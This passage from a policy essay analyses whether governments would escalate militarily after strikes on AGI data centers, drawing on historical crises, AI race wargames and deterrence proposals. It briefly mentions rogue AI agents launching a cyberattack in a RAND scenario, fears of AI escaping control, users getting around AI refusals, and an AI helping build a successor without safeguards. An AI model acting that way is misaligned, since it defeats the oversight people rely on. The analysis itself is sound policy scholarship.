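The Soviet Union came closer to attacking in 1969. Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island in March, and Moscow spent the summer hinting that it might attack China's nuclear sites in response. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington, Boris Davydov, asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to such a strike. Both countries had nuclear weapons by then, but China had few and no good way to deliver them.

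Moscow didn't attack, and Beijing agreed to talks. Michael Gerson's history *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010) suggests that disaster nearly followed. Chinese leaders wrongly suspected that the talks were a cover for a surprise attack. In October, most of them left Beijing, and the defense minister, Lin Biao, put the armed forces on alert, including the small nuclear force. The threat to the nuclear program was real and the fear behind the alert was sincere, but the alert came from misreading the talks, and it's hard to see how one could separate the fear from the misreading.

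### Japan in 1941

Japan did attack the United States. In the summer of 1941 the United States, which had for years supplied about 80 percent of Japan's oil, froze Japanese assets and cut off the supply. The Japanese navy had enough oil in storage for perhaps two years. American shipyards were also building a fleet that Japan could not match. Japanese planners expected their navy to be about 70 percent as large as the American one at the end of 1941, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944.

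Scott Sagan argues in *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988) that Japan's leaders acted rationally and understood American strength. They thought they would probably lose a long war, but they considered it worse to give up their conquests in China and depend on American goodwill. They also knew that their chances would shrink every month they waited.

Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 seems to fit the stakes argument more closely than any other case. Japan's leaders correctly understood the pressure they were under, which came from a supply cutoff rather than bombs, and they deliberately escalated against a stronger country. A government that had lost both its data centers and its access to advanced chips might see its own position as similar.

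However, Japan's leaders also thought the war could end tolerably. They planned to seize the oil fields of Southeast Asia, build a ring of defended islands and wait for the Americans to decide that retaking them was not worth the lives it would take. Desperation made them willing to gamble that the war would stay limited. They also didn't have to fear nuclear retaliation, and they probably wouldn't have attacked Pearl Harbor if they had expected the United States to destroy Tokyo the next morning.

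### The Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is often cited to show that leaders will risk nuclear war over the balance of power. Khrushchev had far fewer missiles that could reach the United States than Kennedy had aimed at the Soviet Union, and he put medium-range missiles in Cuba partly to close the gap. Copeland emphasizes American fear of losing ground. Kennedy later told his adviser Theodore Sorensen that he had thought the chance of war was between one in three and even.

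Kennedy and his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, don't seem to have believed that the missiles changed much, though. McNamara said during the crisis that they made no difference to the strategic balance, although the Joint Chiefs disagreed. Kennedy remarked that it hardly mattered whether a missile that killed you came from the Soviet Union or from ninety miles away. He was more worried about what would happen to his credibility, and to West Berlin, if he accepted the missiles after publicly warning against them.

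If that's right, Kennedy accepted an enormous risk without thinking that the missiles in Cuba would settle which country dominated. The crisis therefore shows that a president might risk nuclear war after a strike on data centers even without believing that AGI would be decisive, since pride, promises and allies might be enough. Khrushchev, who was trying to catch up, withdrew the missiles and accepted Soviet inferiority for the time being, and he and his successors then built more missiles.

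### Attacks on nuclear programs

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the instances from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons. They then looked for what distinguished these from the many more cases in which no state considered an attack.

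Three things made a government more likely to attack a rival's nuclear program or seriously plan to: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the state building the bomb, and differing foreign policies. All three make a rival's bomb more threatening. A theory based only on shifts in power would not easily explain their effect, because a bomb adds about as much power to a friendly democracy as to a hostile dictatorship, yet hardly anyone in Washington proposed bombing Britain's nuclear program. Governments seem to react both to how much power a rival will have and to what they think it will do with that power.

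The United States and China disagree on many issues, fought each other in Korea and have very different governments, so by these measures each would find the other's AGI quite threatening. However, the states attacked in Fuhrmann and Kreps's cases could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Debs and Monteiro's theory of hidden investments, which they apply to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, holds that a government attacks when the power shift it fears is large compared with the losses it expects from a war. The Bush administration expected to beat Iraq with small losses, but no government could expect that in a war with China or the United States.

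### What Iraq, Syria and Iran did after attacks on their nuclear programs

Governments that have lost valued programs to air strikes offer some evidence on the second part of the argument. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Iraq did not retaliate. It was nine months into a war with Iran and had almost no way of hitting Israel. It complained to the UN Security Council, which unanimously condemned the attack.

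After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein restarted his nuclear program in secret. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had been drifting toward a nuclear weapons option without a clear commitment, and that the attack led to a determined covert program with far more staff and money. Iraq responded by rebuilding, as skeptics of escalation would expect, but it also wanted the bomb more than it had before the strike.

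Syria did even less after Israel destroyed a building in its eastern desert on September 6, 2007. The International Atomic Energy Agency later judged that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor. Israel said nothing about the strike for more than a decade, partly so that President Bashar al-Assad would not feel forced to respond. Assad denied that the building had been a reactor, had the ruins cleared and put up another structure on the site. Acknowledging the reactor would have meant admitting both a secret nuclear program and a humiliating loss.

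A missile strike is usually hard to hide, but the strike on Syria's reactor shows that an attacker and a victim can keep one quiet for years if both want to. Secrecy was easier there because the reactor was remote and had few workers and no customers. If a strike shut down a gigawatt AI campus, its engineers, its investors and the companies renting its chips would all know within hours.

Iran escalated much further in June 2025. Israel opened its attack on June 13 with strikes on nuclear sites, missile forces, senior commanders and scientists. Over twelve days Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles and around a thousand drones at Israel. When American bombers then hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, Iran's three most important nuclear sites, Iran retaliated very mildly against the United States. It launched 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, after giving enough warning for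 everyone to take shelter. Nobody died, and a ceasefire followed the next day.

The attack on Iran's most valuable facilities drew the smaller response. Iran was already fighting Israel and had good reason to keep the United States out of the war. Its leaders could tell their public that they had struck back while signaling to Washington that they were done retaliating. They also had a stock of enriched uranium that may have survived the bombing and that they could use to rebuild.

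Iran did not show the same restraint in the next war. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran fired at Israel, at American bases and at Gulf states that hosted American forces, and it disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Its nuclear program was in worse shape than in 2025, so Iran had less of a program to defend. But the threat to the regime had grown, and that seems to explain the wider response better. This suggests that a government might tolerate losing even a precious program to a strike, but retaliate more widely if it thought the regime would fall too. A leader who expected a rival's AGI to bring down his government might see the loss of a data center as a threat to the regime.

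Iran attacked Amazon's Gulf data centers with drones on the second day of that war. The attacks are useful evidence about targeting, though not about the effects of beliefs about AGI. A state under attack by stronger enemies considered commercial computing sites worth hitting in countries that had not started the war, and it used drones that cost very little compared with the buildings.

None of these victims had nuclear weapons, and all were weaker than their attackers. That probably made them more cautious than the United States or China would be. It also meant they had fewer ways to frighten an attacker into stopping.

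The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is one example of escalation between nuclear powers. India struck what it called terrorist camps in Pakistan, and the two sides exchanged drones and missiles for several days. On May 10 India hit Pakistani air bases, including one in Rawalpindi close to the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan fired missiles at Indian bases the same day. It also told reporters that the body controlling its nuclear weapons would meet, then denied it. A ceasefire took effect within hours. Pakistan had deliberately escalated and hinted that it might go further, but each side could stop without conceding anything permanent, and neither thought its long-term place in the world depended on that week's fighting.

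### Intelligence Rising

No government has yet faced a rival close to a decisive AGI advantage, so researchers have simulated the situation in games. The largest published record comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the race to advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

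Usually 8 to 12 people played, split into four teams. Two teams played the American and Chinese governments, and two played technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covered about two years. A team could take two policy actions of its own invention and choose how to divide its AI research, and it could keep either secret. All the teams committed to their moves before learning the others' moves. A facilitator then decided what happened, often with dice, and tracked each team's budget and its "soft," "hard" and "cyber" power. The most advanced technology in the game was "radically transformative AI," roughly equivalent to AGI and defined as AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deployed it had to roll dice to find out whether it was safe.

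In "quite a few games," the trailing government and company attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the top of the tree. The typical example is a joint Chinese cyber operation against Alphabet, intended to halt or steal its research. Some games went on to open warfare, and players used nuclear weapons in a few. Before the endgame, military force usually mattered little, except over Taiwan.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain the attacks mainly by what players thought was at stake. Without an earlier agreement guaranteeing other states' autonomy, the side that was behind could see the leader's deployment as a threat to its existence and feel justified in attacking. The timing fits this explanation, since players who simply enjoyed fighting would probably have started earlier. Misreading also explains little, because the attackers generally knew from public research or their own spies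 that the leader was close.

But some players feared that a rival's AI would escape control. The facilitators say that a state sometimes attacked because the leading companies were neglecting safety, most often when two American firms were racing each other and China was watching. A state that attacks for this reason isn't acting on a belief that the winner will dominate, and it might even accept a rival's victory if the rival slowed down.

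The rules also pushed players toward the same behavior. The game normally ended at about the point when someone deployed the most advanced AI, so an attacker faced no consequences in the next election or the following decade. Each kind of power counted toward winning. Unlike real leaders, players knew that a last turn was coming. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The moderator's judgment may be sensible, but players had to treat it as true for the rest of the game.

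The players weren't typical either. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry a lot about AI, and at least 39 of the 43 included people who worked on AI or its governance or were training to. Many had presumably read the argument for decisive advantage before playing. The study consists of the recollections of three facilitators, who had helped design the game and had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) presented the project as validating fears about runaway competition. The games would be stronger evidence for those fears if skeptics like Fearon had written the rules and generals had played.

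In the game, more than one team very often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, an outcome the facilitators call "winners take all." These ties cast doubt on the decision to attack, because the players who attacked behaved as though a single team would get there first and dominate.

The study contains much less about how victims reacted, which matters most here. When spies stole the leader's research late in a game, teams' responses ranged from cyber and military attacks to hurried negotiations, and sometimes no team responded. In one example, China blockaded Taiwan's chip exports, which slowed the American companies. The United States responded and global stability fell, but the two sides contained the escalation. The facilitators also observed that fighting gave teams a strong incentive to rush their AI into use in the confusion. A victim that still had a nearly finished system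 might also rush it into use, which would be dangerous even if neither side launched more missiles.

### RAND's exercises

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as senior American officials who have to advise the president during an AI crisis. Rich Girven, writing for the RAND team, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios. Each run lasted about two hours, and the total was more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players a run.

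The scenario closest to this subject is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Players first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government help. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage favored a tougher response, which Predd and colleagues say would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' views on that advantage also influenced how seriously they considered steps that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

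Here the players' stated reasons link their belief in a decisive AGI advantage to their recommendation, a link that historical records usually lack. Those most worried about threats to humanity, however, favored giving up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. People who think AGI will be extremely powerful may therefore disagree about what to do in a crisis, depending on whether they fear the rival or AGI itself.

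We can't tell from the exercises whether belief in a first-mover advantage caused the aggression, because nobody assigned the players their opinions. A player who already thinks that China is dangerous and Washington is too timid will probably find first-mover advantage convincing and also want a tough response. The players also hadn't lost anything, since nobody in the scenario had bombed an American data center.

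Another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, did begin with a worldwide cyberattack, carried out by rogue AI agents. Predd and colleagues found that players needed to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response. This is a problem for any theory in which stakes alone drive escalation, because even if high stakes made officials desperate to act, they would still have to work out who was behind a cyberattack.

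### Games in which misreading or technology drove the result

*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation with American and Chinese participants, which Swaine, a China specialist, helped organize. According to the paper, the American team thought it was showing restraint, while the Chinese team saw it as preparing for combat. This misreading did not depend on any belief about AGI. The players had time and a shared facilitator and still misread each other badly, so a government that had just been struck would be unusually lucky to understand the attacker's aims correctly.

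A larger experiment studied the fear of losing the nuclear deterrent, which gives leaders their best reason to escalate. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). They varied whether a team could hack the enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own system might be vulnerable. Players who feared for their own system did not rush to use nuclear weapons before losing them. Teams that could hack the enemy were more dangerous, because they became overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

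This counts against the idea that a government would attack as soon as its deterrent seemed at risk. It fits Blainey's finding that leaders start wars when they expect to win. It also suggests that the attacker with an AI advantage may be more likely than the frightened victim to escalate further. But the vulnerability in the game was uncertain and possibly fixable. A team that expected to lose its deterrent permanently within a year might have behaved differently.

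The design of that experiment is more useful for the AGI question than its result, because most wargames don't vary one thing at a time. A review in War on the Rocks found that most games billed as analytic had too few runs, weak controls and little attention to statistical significance. Players' backgrounds also create biases that are hard to measure, according to the review.

To test the stakes argument properly, researchers would tell half the teams that experts expect AGI to settle who dominates, and the other half that experts expect it to be a valuable industry. Both groups would then lose the same data center in the game. If 40 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second would escalate, researchers would need roughly 80 teams in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Intelligence Rising had 43 games in all, and nobody divided them this way.

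Small games are still worth running. In a separate War on the Rocks article, a group of wargamers argue that a game played once or twice is valuable mainly for showing how and why players reach their decisions, which makes the discussion afterward essential. If a team fired missiles after losing a data center, researchers could ask whether it was trying to save its place in the race or to punish the attacker.

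### Survey and laboratory experiments

Survey experiments can include more participants than wargames can. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks described a country close to building a nuclear weapon and asked Americans and Britons whether they would support attacking its nuclear sites. They randomly varied a few facts, including whether the country was a democracy. Support for an attack was about 11 percentage points lower among Americans, and 13 points lower among Britons, when the country was a democracy. Respondents found democracies less threatening and thought it more wrong to attack them.

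Every version described the same coming shift in power, so the respondents were reacting to who would hold the power. This agrees with what Fuhrmann and Kreps found about how governments behave. Applied to AGI, the finding suggests that an American president would be much more alarmed by a Chinese monopoly than a British one, even if the two systems had identical capabilities. But the respondents were ordinary citizens with nothing at stake, and the target was a country without nuclear weapons.

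Dustin Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) tested the commitment problem in a laboratory. Volunteers bargained over real money while their relative strength shifted from round to round, and either side could stop bargaining and fight. Conflict became more likely when future rounds counted for more, because a player about to weaken had more to lose from later bargains. So people do sometimes respond to a coming loss of power as the theory predicts, even with complete information and no history of hatred. However, the players risked only a few dollars, and losing a fight did them no further harm.

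These surveys and bargaining games mostly put people in the position of a state deciding whether to strike first. It is harder to know how they would respond after a nuclear-armed rival had struck first and destroyed their data center.

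## Ways to reduce escalation driven by stakes

Much of the usual advice for preventing a nuclear war by mistake would do nothing to stop a leader who understood a strike correctly and still wanted to escalate. For example, governments could keep AI computing separate from nuclear command, so that bombing a training campus never cuts off contact with a submarine or disables a radar. That is worth doing, but the desert campus in the earlier example was already separate, and its owners still had a motive to escalate.

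Marking military AI clearly has a similar limit. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and AI companies that would make military AI easy to tell from civilian AI, for instance by running it on distinct hardware. Missiles and space rockets are a good precedent. The superpowers deployed them in much the same way in the 1960s, but by the 1970s the missiles were in buried silos and the space rockets still stood above ground, so satellite photographs could distinguish them. However, a state that fears subjection through AGI would also fear civilian data centers, since the same system could plan a supply chain or a war. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at nearly the same time, which already removes most of the fear of a decisive lead.

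Separation and marking might even make a deliberate strike more tempting, because an attacker who is sure they won't hit anything nuclear by accident has one less reason to hold back.

The remaining remedies have to change the leader's calculation. In the earlier inequality, escalation is worthwhile when p × g × L is greater than r × 100, so a remedy must either lower p, g or L, or raise r.

| Quantity | What could change it |
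|---|---|
| L, the loss from subjection | Limits on what the winner of the race can do to the loser |
| p, the chance that AGI is decisive | Forces and defenses that would survive a rival's AGI, or evidence that leads don't last |
| g, how much escalation helps | Spare computing capacity and fast repairs, which leave less for force to achieve |
| r, the added risk of nuclear war | Threats of retaliation |

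The same inequality applies to a state deciding whether to strike first, with its own values for the terms. Most of the proposals concern that state's decision, and some of them seem to work differently when applied to a victim deciding how to respond.

### Denial, punishment and reassurance

In his chapter in the same volume, Karl Mueller sorts the ways to prevent attacks on AGI programs into three approaches. "Protect and preempt" makes an attack unlikely to succeed, "threaten and respond" makes it too costly, and "reassure and reward" makes leaving the program alone look better than attacking it. Deterrence theorists would call these approaches denial, punishment and positive inducements.

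Protection includes air defenses, decoys, hardened buildings and spare capacity. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the rival believing a promise or a threat, because the defenses are already in place. But the defender has to spend money and accept slower AI progress up front, and an attacker can look for whatever is still exposed. Mueller adds that lowering the odds of success does little to deter an attack that takes almost no resources to try, as with some cyberattacks. The "preempt" half of the approach means destroying a rival's weapons before it can use them, which could start the war that the approach is meant to prevent.

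Protection also affects whether the victim escalates after a strike. A state that has lost a fifth of its computing capacity but can move its most important training run elsewhere within a week has much less to gain by escalating, so g is low for both sides.

Threatening punishment is easier for a state that already has a powerful military, but the threat works worst against the leaders who most fear a rival's decisive AGI advantage. Suppose a trailing state sets L at 60 and thinks a strike would improve its odds by 0.3. If it gives AGI a 30 percent chance of being decisive, it should accept about 5 points of added nuclear risk, so a threat that raises the risk by 10 points will deter it. If it gives AGI a 90 percent chance, it should accept about 16 points, and the same threat will not deter it.

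Threatening to destroy the attacker's data centers in return may not help either. A state that is losing the race might gladly give up its own data centers to destroy its rival's, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for the opponent's queen in chess. The threatened punishment therefore has to be worse than the attack, so a government that makes such a threat is promising to escalate if deterrence fails. Some ways to make the threat believable are also unpleasant. Mueller mentions, for example, putting the likely targets near civilians, so that a strike looks more likely to lead to escalation, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers far from cities.

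Of the three approaches, only reassurance directly addresses desperation. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss might feel much as Japan's did in 1941, and threats alone did not deter Japan. But reputations change slowly, and a suspicious government will usually find some action or remark that confirms its suspicions. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well.

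These approaches can also conflict with each other. Leaving its own data centers open to attack can reassure a state's rival, but at the expense of protecting them. Sharing technology may reduce hostility while making the rival more capable. Mueller finds fewer conflicts in resilience and in better tools for tracing attacks, neither of which gives a state much power to harm others.

### Resilience without promises

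Frelinger and Mueller base their AGI Rideout strategy on this idea. The name recalls nuclear forces that can "ride out" an attack. The strategy's two main parts are for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that a rival's AI might produce. It aims to avoid disaster however the race goes and to keep as many options as possible for later, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

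This approach largely avoids the commitment problem, because a government confident that it could survive its rival's AGI would not need to trust the rival's promises. The first part of the strategy lowers g, and the second lowers p because an advantage that the other side can counter is not decisive.

Rideout has two weaknesses. Nobody can be certain of countering weapons that don't exist yet, so the second part of the strategy will do little to reassure a leader who already believes in unlimited AGI powers. The strategy also mainly protects the country that adopts it. If American data centers were becoming nearly impossible to destroy, a frightened Chinese government might decide that it was about to lose its last chance to stop an American monopoly. Rideout would be safer if China did the same things at about the same time.

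Michael Mazarr's proposal, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, gives more attention to the rival. He calls it Resilient Equilibrium, and it has four elements:

1. The United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, and Washington is open about its military posture and avoids using new AI capabilities to subjugate others.
2. Washington learns as much as it can about AI programs abroad and gets better at tracing attacks.
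3. It invests enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.
4. It makes AI infrastructure and society in general more resilient, from dispersed data centers to practice at running essential services in a degraded state.

Mazarr admits that the pledges would be too weak alone, given how little the two governments trust each other. The resilience matters most to him because he wants it to deter attacks as secure retaliation did in the Cold War, so that no attacker could imagine getting away with a strike.

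Mazarr's optimism depends on how he expects superintelligence to arrive. He thinks it will come through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with years of testing and manufacturing between many discoveries and their use. If so, no single moment would let one country impose its will on the other. Fearon's bargaining model also predicts peace when change is gradual, so Mazarr's plan should work well under conditions where there is less need for it. He accepts that beliefs matter as much as reality, and that a single profound threshold could change how both sides behave. In that case the pledges would help least just as one side was falling behind. The third element could cause trouble even earlier, because one country's effort not to fall behind looks a lot like an effort to get ahead.

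### Promises that AGI could break

Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* examines why a rival should believe that a country with AGI will continue to keep its word. They want the United States to show that it would not threaten the survival of other states (they call this "trampling") even if AGI made it easy. This would lower L, because coming second would no longer mean subjection.

They identify two obstacles. The "power shift" problem is that AGI changes the consequences of breaking a promise. A president today might fear losing allies or trade, but those losses might hardly affect a country that dominated all others. The "type shift" problem is that a government's aims can change. A restrained government could lose an election, or the same officials could become more ambitious once dominance was within reach.

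Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't help much. Ordinarily, this kind of signal works because a sincere state will spend money that an insincere one won't. Here an aggressive state has even more reason to spend than a sincere one, because avoiding a preventive war lets it reach AGI and then dominance. Its rival therefore can't tell from the spending which kind of state it faces.

A penalty for breaking the promise is more useful, but it has to be enormous. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive state keeps the promise only if the penalty is at least as large as its gain from exploiting the advantage. Reputational damage is probably not enough, because American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefits.

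One option is to impose a material penalty for attacking first. The United States could put a large share of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This would work only if the host could act before American forces arrived to retake the chips, and if the chips were valuable enough to matter to a country with AGI. Another option is a switch that automatically cuts power to important military data centers if sensors detect an American first strike. The closest precedent is the 2015 UN resolution on Iran's nuclear program, under which one participant's complaint could bring sanctions back unless the Security Council voted otherwise. A false alarm would be much more serious with the switch than with sanctions, because it could leave a country defenseless.

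Patell and Guest also discuss ways to make trampling physically difficult. One is "active shields", an idea they take from Eric Drexler's 1987 book on nanotechnology, which are weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. The rival would have to be sure that nobody could fool the sensors, remove the restrictions or build ordinary weapons elsewhere. A simpler version would disable a missile if it entered the rival's airspace, because a machine can detect where it is much more easily than whether its country has been attacked. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. But users often get around such refusals, the AI might help build a successor that lacks them, and the rival would have to rule out secret systems elsewhere.

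Other measures need no new technology. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, or demand fuller reports on secret weapons programs. The wording of a consultation requirement would matter. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week, which could exclude an AI-enabled attack that ends within hours. Some reforms could also backfire. New rules for AI-derived weapons, for example, might convince Beijing that Washington was about to acquire them.

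None of this would reassure a rival certain of both American dominance and American malice. Patell and Guest think real governments will be much less sure, and that a promise may only have to hold until the other side catches up. In their model, which is a rough guide, a rival refrains from war only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is no greater than the rival's loss from war divided by its loss from being trampled. With those losses at 10 and 60, the limit is about 17 percent. If each of the next two American elections had a 10 percent chance of producing an aggressive president, the combined chance would be 19 percent, and the promise would fail.

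That calculation assumes that war would certainly prevent the trampling. If war improved the rival's chance of avoiding it by only 0.3, the limit would rise to about 56 percent and the same promise would be good enough. So a country whose AI program is hard to destroy needs less trust from its rivals. Resilience can therefore support reassurance, even though the two sometimes conflict.

After a strike, however, the attacker may be the state that most needs to be believed. Nobody can set up chip escrow or active shields in days, so they would have to exist already. The attacker's quickest way to convince others might be to shut down its own largest training sites and let inspectors in.

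### Caring less about the lead, or giving it up

A government can also lower its own estimate of the loss without any promise from its rival. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, uses "restraint" in this sense. They argue that a gap between the United States and a rival matters only if it is large enough to undermine American security, and that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat. Washington could then concentrate on the economic benefits. This advice would be very useful to a president worried about prestige or growth, but would do little for one who thought AGI was about to defeat the nuclear deterrent, because Lonergan and Jensen's confidence is based partly on that deterrent.

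AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes much further and proposes removing the lead itself. In its "Plan A" scenario, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public, lets dozens of companies around the world catch up, and deliberately enters "mutually assured compute destruction." Since no country has a decisive lead, none has to promise not to abuse one. But each has to keep trusting that the others aren't running a secret project. The leading country also has to give away its advantage first, which Trump has shown no wish to do. Plan A also relies on computing capacity that rivals can destroy, which conflicts with the resilience that Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller want.

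### The dilemma of informing leaders

All these measures require leaders who take AGI seriously enough to adopt them. But explaining AGI's power to leaders could also make them more willing to use force, a dilemma Clark saw in RAND's findings.

There is a strong case for explaining AGI development to US officials. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* estimates that in 2025 only a handful of people in all three branches of the US government understood what was happening. A government with so little understanding would probably not have dispersed its data centers or worked out what to say to Beijing in a crisis.

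But the people doing the explaining often make the stakes sound higher. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025) calls for more openness between government and industry and more diplomacy with China, which are both sensible preparations. He also says that AGI is a greater challenge than nuclear threats and that there may be only three years to act. The *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, is openly about beating China. The memorandum, which Chinese officials can also read, includes American "domination" in its stated objective.

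Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival is insecure. He concedes that the US government has fairly little influence over such claims, because companies have strong reasons to attract investment with them. An official who wants Congress to fund expensive defenses also has to make AGI sound dangerous, in testimony that may frighten Beijing.

The effect of a briefing depends on which parts of the calculation it covers. Suppose a president starts with p at 0.2, g at 0.3, L at 60 and r at 0.1. The left side of the inequality is 3.6 and the right side is 10, so he wouldn't escalate. A briefing about AGI's power that raises p to 0.6 brings the left side to 10.8, just enough to change his mind. If the same briefing also lowers g to 0.15 by explaining how quickly data centers can recover and how little bombing the rival would achieve, the left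 side drops to 5.4. He still doesn't escalate, though he is much more worried than before. This works only if force really would achieve little. Otherwise, an honest briefing could make escalation more likely.

Better evidence about p would also help. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercises, described by Predd and colleagues, players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI gave a durable first-mover advantage. An office that had spent years recording how long rivals took to match each breakthrough could at least give a president an estimate based on past cases. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a newer RAND strategy, Freedom of Action, that would fund some of this groundwork, including information for decision-makers, technology to verify agreements, and emergency plans prepared in advance.

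Keeping leaders uninformed about AGI is unlikely to work for long. Within hours of a strike, a president who had never thought about AGI would hear the argument that it would give a decisive advantage, probably from the advisers who believed it most, and would have little time to hear the case against it.
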